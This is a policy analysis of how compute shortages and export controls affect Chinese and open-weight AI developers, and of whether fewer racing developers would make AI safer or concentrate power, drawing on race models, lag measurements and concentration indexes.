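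This is a forecast by unnamed people about a worst case, and the 90 days have not run out. Even under the limit, a developer with a single data center's whole allowance could have trained most of the Chinese models in the table. In three months, 750 H100s running at 40 percent of their nominal 8-bit speed could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the developer would have had no compute left for experiments, and newer models are larger. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has about three trillion parameters. Z.ai had planned to release it in November and then hoped for the end of the year, but one person familiar with the work said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

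Z.ai has its own Chinese chips and Moonshot mostly rents American ones, which makes them a useful comparison for the coming year. If Moonshot's releases slow much more than Z.ai's, the likely reason is the loss of rented compute. If both slow equally, the cause is more likely something they share, such as tougher safeguards against distillation.

### How short of compute Chinese developers were

Chinese developers never lost access to American chips completely, so their record shows the effects of partial scarcity. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects in its baseline that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be 6 times all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The ratio would be 12 if the U.S. government enforced its limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses. If the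 American total is the same in both cases, roughly half of the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027 depends on those three channels.

The scale of smuggling and disguised rental is hard to establish because the people involved hide it. On November 23 the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

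Stockpiled chips also helped. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. The Chinese state also supports its developers. State-backed funds invested in Z.ai before it went public, and several local governments subsidize compute for AI companies.

Chip stockpiles and a government determined to keep them in business make Chinese developers look more resilient to scarcity than they would have been on their own. A small American lab that couldn't afford enough chips in 2026 probably had neither. But once prices fell, it could legally buy any chip it could pay for, which Chinese developers could not.

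A rough calculation suggests how much a tighter blockade would cost. By the earlier formula for a follower's lag, if efficiency grows fourfold and compute fivefold a year, doubling the leader's compute advantage adds

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 20} \approx 0.23 \text{ years}$$

or just under three months, however large the gap was to begin with. Halving Chinese developers' compute would therefore cost them about three months if their compute then kept growing as fast as the leaders'. It might not. By 2030, under strict enforcement, Rhodium expects the American total to be 5 times the Chinese one if Chinese chip production expands quickly and 17 times if it doesn't.

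### Who stayed near the frontier and who withdrew

In the spring of 2026, several Chinese developers were close behind the leading American companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. The best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 159.4. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order within each group is uncertain.

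By August the Chinese models were good enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025 but which, they argue, nobody used for economically valuable work.

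Other Chinese developers scaled back. 01.AI, a startup founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, stopped training very large models in early 2025. Lee said that only big technology companies could afford to keep training them. Baichuan, another well-funded startup, narrowed its focus to medicine.

The controls can't fully explain these withdrawals, because Moonshot and DeepSeek faced the same controls and stayed. Money mattered a great deal. DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing and Alibaba had its own cloud business, whereas 01.AI had to persuade investors to pay for each new model while competitors gave theirs away. But the controls made compute more expensive for everyone in China, and higher costs usually drive out the companies with the least money first, so the controls may well have contributed without being decisive.

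The same controls also applied to every Chinese developer. This put them in roughly the same position relative to one another as the six developers in the example, where an equal cut removed nobody as long as each needed only a certain fraction of the leader's compute. None had to compete at home with a rival that could buy as many chips as it liked. A small American laboratory has to compete with such rivals, so the survival of Moonshot and Z.ai is only weak evidence that it would survive too.

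### How the open-weight lag is calculated

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so the distance between open and closed models is a rough measure of how they have fared. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the usual way of expressing it in time. If an open model comes out on date $D$ with a score of $S$, and $T$ is the first date on which any closed model scored at least $S$, then

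$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, so a developer can be only a few months behind and still have a clearly weaker model.

The four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured in the first half of 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous measurement, in October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

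The direction of this change is plausible, but its size is uncertain. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, an independent calculation from the same scores, notes that the index uses item response theory, a technique from exam scoring for comparing students who took different tests. New results can therefore shift old scores. In October Epoch AI put the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at 7 points, but in the later data they are only 2.7 points apart. A point was evidently worth less in October, and part of the extra month could come from the revision. Individual models can be further behind than the average. Kimi K2.5 was almost six months behind at its release, because GPT-5 had already scored higher in August 2025.

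The newest overall figure, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The open-weight lag has probably not changed dramatically since Epoch AI's measurement, but the two indexes are too different to show whether it has shrunk.

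Tests of particular skills tend to show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

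Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on those with private questions. These comparisons also exclude closed developers' unreleased models.

Moonshot's release schedule directly affects the lag, which grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. If Moonshot were the only developer of leading open-weight models and each new model came out two months behind, the lag would rise from two months to eight and average five with six months between releases, or rise to fourteen and average eight with a year between them. Other developers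 release models in between, so the real increase would be smaller unless they slowed down as well. On the other hand, a developer that had lost half its compute would probably release models that were more than two months behind.

### Many firms in two countries

Chinese organizations released more "frontier" models than American organizations in 2025, according to Akimitsu's count, which defines the term broadly. His figures show development spread across many firms but increasingly concentrated in a few countries.

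| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models counted | 121 | 164 | 23 |
| From Chinese organizations | not given | 79 (48%) | not given |
| From American organizations | not given | 68 (41%) | not given |
| HHI by country | about 2,977 | 4,040–4,150 | about 5,539 |
| HHI by firm | near 500 | about 490 | near 500 |

The country figure for 2025 can be calculated from the shares in the table. China's 48.2 percent and America's 41.5 percent together contribute about 4,040 points, and the remaining 17 models could add at most 107.

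Grouping firms by country always raises the index, or leaves it unchanged if every country has one firm. If $s_i$ is each firm's percentage share, then

$$\text{HHI}_{\text{country}} = \text{HHI}_{\text{firm}} + 2\sum_{i<j} s_i s_j$$

where the sum covers every pair of firms in the same country. Take twenty firms with 5 percent each, ten in China and ten in the United States. The index is 500 by firm and 5,000 by country. Nothing about the firms has to change for the country figure to rise. If four of those firms had been in four other countries, with eight each in China and the United States, the country index would have been 3,300.

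Something similar happened between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 index of 2,977 means that no two countries could have had more than about 77 percent of the models, so the rest of the world had at least 23 percent. By 2025 it had only 10 percent. Most of the countries that lost ground were therefore not targets of the controls, and many of their developers could buy American chips freely. Lack of capital is a more likely reason for the decline, although the count of models can't confirm this.

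The rise to 5,539 in 2026 is much less certain. That figure corresponds to 23 models split 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. If two of the 16 had come from the country with 6 instead, the index would have been about 4,930.

Developers in the same country can lose access to compute together. In November 2026, a single American rule put both Moonshot's and Z.ai's next models at risk. A group of twenty developers is therefore much more exposed to this kind of shock if they are based in two countries rather than ten.

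### Who pays for open-weight models

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, but training a new one is harder, so open weights may not prevent consolidation among developers. Amazon, which made the best American open-weight model, is among the world's largest owners of AI compute. Google, which makes the open Gemma models, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, both own large clouds. Moonshot and Z.ai are smaller, but Alibaba has been a major investor in Moonshot.

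Any of these companies could stop releasing model weights, or release them only for its weaker models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, a closed model that scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index.

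Scarcity gives some developers a reason to keep releasing weights. Serving customers takes chips, and a company that publishes its model lets other people run it on their own chips. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Through such companies, a Chinese developer short of accelerators can reach a worldwide market using American ones. But it earns much less from that use than it would from its own service, so it still needs somebody to pay for training.

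### What distillation borrows

Distillation also makes open-weight developers dependent on their closed competitors. A developer sends a stronger model many difficult questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. If it can also get the stronger model's reasoning, it can train its own model on the steps that lead to an answer. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

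That is a small amount of text for model training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, less than a twentieth of what volunteers used to train Covenant-72B. Distilled text is valuable because of its quality, which in this case came from Anthropic's own experiments and training runs. In effect, Moonshot could benefit from compute that export controls would have prevented it from buying.

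The delays of late 2026 are evidence that Chinese developers relied on distilling American models. People familiar with the two companies told Reuters that stronger safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work and were partly to blame for the late arrival of GLM-5.5. However, the accounts are anonymous, and the delays could have had other causes.

Moonshot responded by turning to Google's and Meta's latest models. It could do so only because more than two American companies offered access to strong models. If closed developers consolidated, open-weight developers would have fewer models to learn from, and the remaining owners could more easily cut off their access.

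## The case that fewer racing developers would be safer

If scarcity left fewer frontier developers, the remaining ones might take more care. Testing a model for dangerous behavior takes time and compute, and a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut the tests short. Economists and AI researchers study this pressure with race models, in which developers weigh safety against the chance of finishing first. In most of these models, fewer developers mean less risk, at least over some range. But the models usually treat developers as identical, whereas a shortage would tend to remove the weakest first and might leave others without enough compute for safety work.

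### Why a crowded race is more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the simplest version of the argument. In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

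A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe AI at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (This is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory can know its budget without knowing how hard powerful AI is to build.) All the teams then choose the same safety level, and in equilibrium none of them gains by changing it. If one team lowers $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it gains something and risks something:

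1. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ on average and losing to an equally careful rival is worth $s(1-e)$, a difference of $se$. The team therefore gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
2. It had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The team therefore loses $\varepsilon/n$.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{disaster risk} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

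as long as $\mu$ is below $en$. Above that, the teams choose complete safety.

As more teams join, the gain stays the same but the loss shrinks, because a team in a crowded race will probably not win and so has little chance of success to put at risk. When $\mu = e = 1$, the risk of disaster is 67 percent with three teams and 83 percent with six.

The risk depends only on the ratio $\mu/(en)$, so halving the number of teams has the same effect as halving their enmity. If a shortage turned six companies with an enmity of 0.5 into three national champions with an enmity of 1, the risk would stay at 67 percent.

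A shortage could also change $\mu$, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If some teams got far more compute than others, capability would vary more and skipping precautions would seldom decide the race. But if teams needed the same scarce chips for safety tests and training, skipping the tests would give them a bigger advantage.

### What the teams know about each other

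The benefit of having fewer teams is less certain when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability $x$ then chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams join. When $\mu$ is at least $en - e + 1$, the disaster risk is

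$$\frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n}$$

At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams, 3.1 percent with three or four, 4.0 percent with five, and 6.4 percent with six. In this case, consolidating from six teams to three would halve the risk, but going from three to two would raise it by half.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between them. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which makes winning worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Losing is worth $s(1-e)$. The two are equal when $s = \Delta/e$. If the leader's safety is any higher, the second team prefers to overtake, so the leader stays within that limit and takes few precautions when the gap is small.

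With $\mu = e = 1$, the disaster risk in this version is 86 percent for six teams and 75 percent for three, because the best two of three random teams are usually further apart than the best two of six. But a shortage would not remove teams at random. If the three weakest of the six teams gave up, the top two would be as close as before and the risk would stay at 86 percent.

The frontier of late 2025 resembled this case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute, and a shortage that removed every smaller developer would have left those two just as closely matched.

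### How laboratories discount a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast laboratories race instead of a single choice about safety. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, chooses a share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also runs dangerous systems for longer. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the expected earnings of all of them.

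Suppose that one of $N$ laboratories considers arriving a month later. Let $V$ be the reduction in total hazard if all of them took the extra month. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves only $V/N$. The delay costs it $r$, because it discounts later income. It also costs $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, because rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to earn. Multiplying through by $N$, the laboratory accepts the delay only if

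$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

If a common rule slowed all the laboratories together, none would lose its place, and they would accept the delay whenever $V \ge r$. With three laboratories, $r$ at 0.25 percent a month, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half, $V$ must be at least 8.3 percent a month for a racing laboratory to accept the delay, but only 0.25 percent under the common rule.

More laboratories raise the hurdle because each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals from whom it could win the prize. In Gan's main scenario, $V$ is higher when the race is faster and more of the danger remains to be removed. A higher hurdle therefore means a faster race in that scenario.

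| Laboratories | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set $\kappa$ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The row for three laboratories therefore mostly reflects these inputs. If a full-speed race carried a 25 percent risk instead, the difference between racing and the common rule would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

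In this scenario, two other changes reduce the risk about as much as removing one of three laboratories. Making a head start half as decisive lowers the risk to 49 percent, and raising the share of compute every developer devotes to safety to 25 percent lowers it to 54 percent. The common rule lowers the risk far more, though developers may not accept it.

Two of the assumptions fit a compute shortage poorly. The first is that each laboratory keeps its own compute when the number of laboratories changes, so a laboratory that leaves takes its chips out of the race. In a real shortage, the remaining laboratories would probably rent those chips. The second, made in the main version, is that the laboratories split a fixed hazard equally, so each carries half of it when there are two laboratories and a quarter when there are four.

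Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard. This version fits a compute shortage better, because a developer that stops training frontier models stops adding to the danger. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so a fourth or fifth laboratory makes each of the others race slightly less hard. The total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five, because each is another place where a catastrophe could start.

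A shortage that hit all developers equally might not slow them at all. In the model, their speed depends on how much compute they put into research. If they all lost 40 percent of their compute, they could restore the old pace by raising research from 50 to 83 percent of what was left, and the equations imply that they would. Customers would bear the whole loss, because developers in the model earn nothing from serving them during the race. Real developers need that revenue, so they could not shift nearly as much compute to research, but in 2026 the largest ones restricted their customers' use before they gave up any frontier training.

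A compute shortage that affected developers unequally would slow the race somewhat. Gan calculates that if one of three laboratories cut the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 5 percent, the other two would cut theirs only to 44 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 65 percent. The result would be the same if a shortage forced the first laboratory's cut. If all three cut to 5 percent, the risk would fall to 40 percent.

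### If every laboratory published its findings

In Gan's model, the number of laboratories would not matter if each one published every capability finding immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so there would be no prize to race for. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all the others, so each would have to count all of the added hazard instead of a fraction. The condition for accepting another month would become $V \ge r$, the same as under the common rule. If only the prize were removed and findings stayed private, the risk with three laboratories would be 12 percent instead of 6 percent.

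This result gives little support to open-weight models as they exist now. Their developers usually publish a finished model, often months behind the frontier, and keep at least some of their data and methods private. The Marin project comes much closer to the ideal but has too little compute to influence the leaders. Gan notes that even a short delay in publishing, or any research kept private, restores part of the race, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings. It is also unclear why a leader would agree to give up its lead.

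Still, the result weakens the case for consolidation. If a compute shortage pushed out the developers that publish the most, the race would be smaller but more secretive.

### Dividing a fixed supply of compute

During a shortage, compute can be thought of as a fixed pool that developers divide among themselves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In their model, when a fixed pool is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives is higher.

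They also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to benefit from AGI and above which they expect to be worse off but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses once the number of firms passes the critical number.

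A smaller model with invented numbers has the same features and shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose that each of $n$ developers has $R$ units of resources and spends a share $v$ of them on speed and the rest on safety. In each period it reaches AGI at the rate $Rv$. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe is equal to the winner's $v$. Winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe costs every developer 0.5, and developers discount later payoffs at a rate of 1 per period. If they all choose the same $v$, none gains by changing it when

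$$(1 - 3v) + Rv\,\big[(n-1) - (2.5n-1)\,v\big] = 0$$

The first term reflects each developer's interest in when AGI arrives, and the second reflects the rivalry. The table gives the resulting risk of catastrophe.

| Developers | 0.1 units each | 1 unit each | 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 33.2% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Four | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Six | 33.7% | 34.8% | 35.6% |

With three developers in the race, each expects to gain from AGI and wants it soon. They favor speed when resources are scarce, because AGI would otherwise take too long, and can put more into safety when resources are plentiful. With six, each expects to lose from AGI and wants it to come late. Holding back does delay AGI when resources are scarce, but it achieves little when they are plentiful, because one of the other five will build it soon anyway. The threshold between expecting to gain and expecting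 to lose is four developers, where the expected payoff is exactly zero.

Scarcity can therefore lower the risk by removing developers and raise it by starving those that remain. Suppose that six developers start with one unit each. If three leave and the others keep their unit, the risk falls from 34.8 to 32.3 percent. If the remaining three are left with only 0.1 units each, it is 33.2 percent, so about a third of the benefit has gone. (The direction of these changes matters more than their size, which depends on the invented numbers.)

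In 2026 the largest developers gained compute faster than the rest of the world. If they keep doing so while others leave, the result will be closer to a few developers with ample compute, the safest combination in the table, than to a few with little compute. But nobody knows what the critical number is for real developers. In the example, it would be three if developers lost 1 in a catastrophe instead of 0.5, and six if they lost 0.25.

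According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, a policy that would also concentrate power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can also help in some circumstances, even though it adds another racer. A government project that put safety first might win the race, and might also lead private rivals to be more careful.

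However, a cautious project would seldom win. Suppose a public developer with one unit of compute joined the three that have one unit each, and used only 10 percent of its compute for speed. It would win about 9 percent of the time. If the other three didn't change their behavior, the overall risk would fall only from 32.3 to 30.2 percent. During a shortage, the project might also have to take compute from the private developers, which is harmful when there are few of them.

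### When more rivals mean more caution

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a very different conclusion about the number of developers. Polborn assumes that any developer's technology can cause the catastrophe, not only the winner's. Each of $N$ developers chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone is destroyed.

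Only the loosest restrictions matter for safety in this model, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up strength for nothing. All the developers therefore settle on the same level, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless it is. If winning is worth $w$ compared with a loss of 1 from catastrophe, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the contest rewards an advantage, the chance of catastrophe in Polborn's worked example is

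$$P = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1 + w/N}{\alpha w}\right]^{-1}$$

At $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 30$, this is 29 percent for six developers, 39 percent for three and 42 percent for two. A single developer would have no reason to take any risk. On these assumptions, consolidation makes things worse until only one developer is left.

| Developers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information ($\mu = e = 1$) | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
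| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known ($\mu = 4$, $e = 0.5$) | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Gan | 53% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Polborn ($w = 0.1$, $\alpha = 30$) | 42% | 39% | 35% | 32% |

Each row uses different invented inputs, so only the direction of change within a row is meaningful. The first and last rows differ because of who suffers from a developer's carelessness. In the first, a developer's carelessness matters only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so a developer has less to lose by cutting corners. In the last, a careless developer can destroy itself even if it would have lost the race. More rivals don't reduce that risk, but they do reduce the benefit of cutting corners, because edging ahead of five equal rivals improves the odds of winning less than edging ahead of one.

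Polborn's assumption seems more realistic if systems already in use can cause a catastrophe, since the developer in fifth place also has systems in use. The other assumption fits better if the first very capable AI ends the race. But Polborn's result holds only if developers value winning no more than they fear catastrophe, and it describes only the best of several equilibria. In another, which exists for any number of rivals, everyone abandons restraint.

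In the model, the effect of a shortage also depends on which developer leaves. Safety could improve for everyone if the most reckless one left. If two cautious developers left instead, the most reckless one would still determine the risk, and it would have more to gain from recklessness because it had fewer rivals. Access to chips has no obvious connection with caution, so there is no particular reason to expect a shortage to remove the most reckless developer.

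Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can distort when firms deploy. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are closely related, but a firm may also wait too long so that it can learn from what happens to its rivals. Distillation makes models more alike, so a compute shortage that led more developers to rely on it could increase the pressure to deploy early even as the number of developers fell.

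### Developers that fall behind

Shortages leave some developers further behind than others, and the ones further behind may become less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where people played an online game in pairs. Each player represented a company and in every round chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate payoff, of 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe.

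A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

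The analysis covered 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent of the time when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

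The lack of difference between the two riskier groups is surprising given the payoffs. Over an average game of nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe against an opponent who always chose Safe would expect to earn about 12 units at the 90 percent level, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. If developers behave this way, a trailing developer that takes safety shortcuts to catch up could also make the leader less careful.

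The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34 percent higher for each step they were behind. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again were lower the further behind they were. A simpler analysis, which did not separate these situations, found slightly more Unsafe choices among players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all the results about race position as exploratory because they looked for them only after seeing the data.

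The rules of the game could also explain whatever effect there was. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment at no risk. A setback also harmed only the player who had it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm many people outside the race. Because every game had two players, the experiment can't show whether three competitors would have been more careful than six.

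Theory gives a clearer reason to worry about laggards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know only their own capability, a team half as capable as another takes half the precautions, unless the stronger team is already completely safe. The weaker team's lack of caution matters little in that model because weak teams rarely win. But if any developer can cause a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, a developer that stays in the race with too little compute could be more dangerous than one that leaves.

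### One winner or several

All these arguments depend on how much a developer gains by being first. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first developer to build powerful AI wins everything. Gan assumes that a laboratory arriving a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, and that the losers still have valuable businesses. The AI market of 2026 has been less winner-take-all in some ways, because several developers earn large revenues at once and customers can switch to whichever model is better.

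The number of laboratories matters much less if there is no advantage to arriving first. Going from two to four raises Gan's hurdle from 5.0 to 10.6 percent a month in the main scenario, but only from 0.5 to 1.0 percent when that advantage is removed.

A shortage could make being first more valuable, though, because a developer that fell behind could no longer do as xAI did and buy enough chips to catch up. Four developers face an 81 percent risk in Gan's main scenario, and three face the same risk if a lead counts for twice as much. A shortage that removed one of four developers and doubled the importance of a lead would therefore leave the risk unchanged.

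## The case that fewer developers would entrench power and weaken accountability

Race models estimate how likely developers are to cause a disaster by hurrying. Most barely cover the possibility that the winner's AI works exactly as intended and leaves the winner with more power than anyone can check. Opponents of consolidation worry about that outcome, and also about smaller harms, such as customers having no other supplier and researchers being unable to test companies' claims. Only some of these harms depend on the number of developers. Others depend on how far ahead the leader is or on who owns the data centers, and a few already exist.

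### From one project to three or four

The most detailed argument concerns an extreme case, the merger of all Western work on AGI into a single project. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect such a project to have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would be selling anything similar. It would also probably work more closely with the US government, since officials have limited time and could give more of it to a single project.

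A merger would have advantages too, since Western companies would no longer race one another and thieves would have fewer security systems to attack. But China might respond by speeding up its work and trying harder to steal the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power, though they call the question very unclear. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI (systems with goals that nobody intended) below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing. Hadshar and Davidson also think that the design of a project matters more than the number of projects, so a single project with strong outside checks could be better than several poorly regulated ones.

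How much of this applies to three or four developers? The effect on customers gives a rough idea. In a textbook model by the economist Augustin Cournot, each company decides how much to sell, knowing that larger sales push the price down. If $n$ companies have the same costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, then

$$\frac{\text{amount they sell}}{\text{amount sold under perfect competition}} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

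Six developers would supply 86 percent of what a competitive market would, three would supply 75 percent and one would supply 50 percent. Going from six to three therefore harms customers less than half as much as going from three to one. During a shortage, the harm might not appear, because the number of chips would limit sales before the developers had any reason to restrict supply. It would appear later if chips became plentiful and the missing developers had not returned.

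Having rivals does not guarantee that everyone gets the best systems, though. Anthropic had strong competitors, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, it had not released its Mythos model widely and was using it with partners to find and fix security flaws. The restriction had an obvious safety reason, but others still could not use the model.

Developers also decide what customers may do with a model, how long to keep their data and when to suspend an account. Marciniak, who calls this private governance, thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to their lives, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Consolidation directly affects only how hard the provider is to replace. A law could require providers to explain their decisions and hear appeals even if there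 were only three of them. Without such a law, customers may have no recourse except to switch providers, even if there are six.

### Rivals, staff and inspectors

Rivals are well placed to notice misconduct, because their engineers understand the technology and they have a commercial reason to embarrass a competitor. However, a government can inspect three companies more thoroughly than six. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival has a 20 percent chance of exposing a particular piece of misconduct. Suppose also that the government divides 12 inspectors equally among the developers, and that each inspector has a 10 percent chance of finding misconduct at their assigned company. If all these chances are independent, the misconduct has about a 73 percent chance of being exposed with six developers and a 58 percent chance with three.

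| Developers | Exposed by a rival | Exposed by an inspector | Exposed by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 67% | 19% | 73% |
| Four | 49% | 27% | 63% |
| Three | 36% | 34% | 58% |
| Two | 20% | 47% | 57% |
| One | 0% | 72% | 72% |

On these numbers, a single developer is nearly as easy to catch as one of six. Developers are hardest to catch when their number is in between, which is where a shortage might well leave the industry. The result depends heavily on the number of inspectors. With six inspectors instead of 12, the chance of catching a single developer falls to 47 percent, while the chance of catching one of six developers falls only to 71 percent. Inspectors also have to be independent, which is hardest to arrange for a single national project, because its success matters to the government that employs the inspectors.

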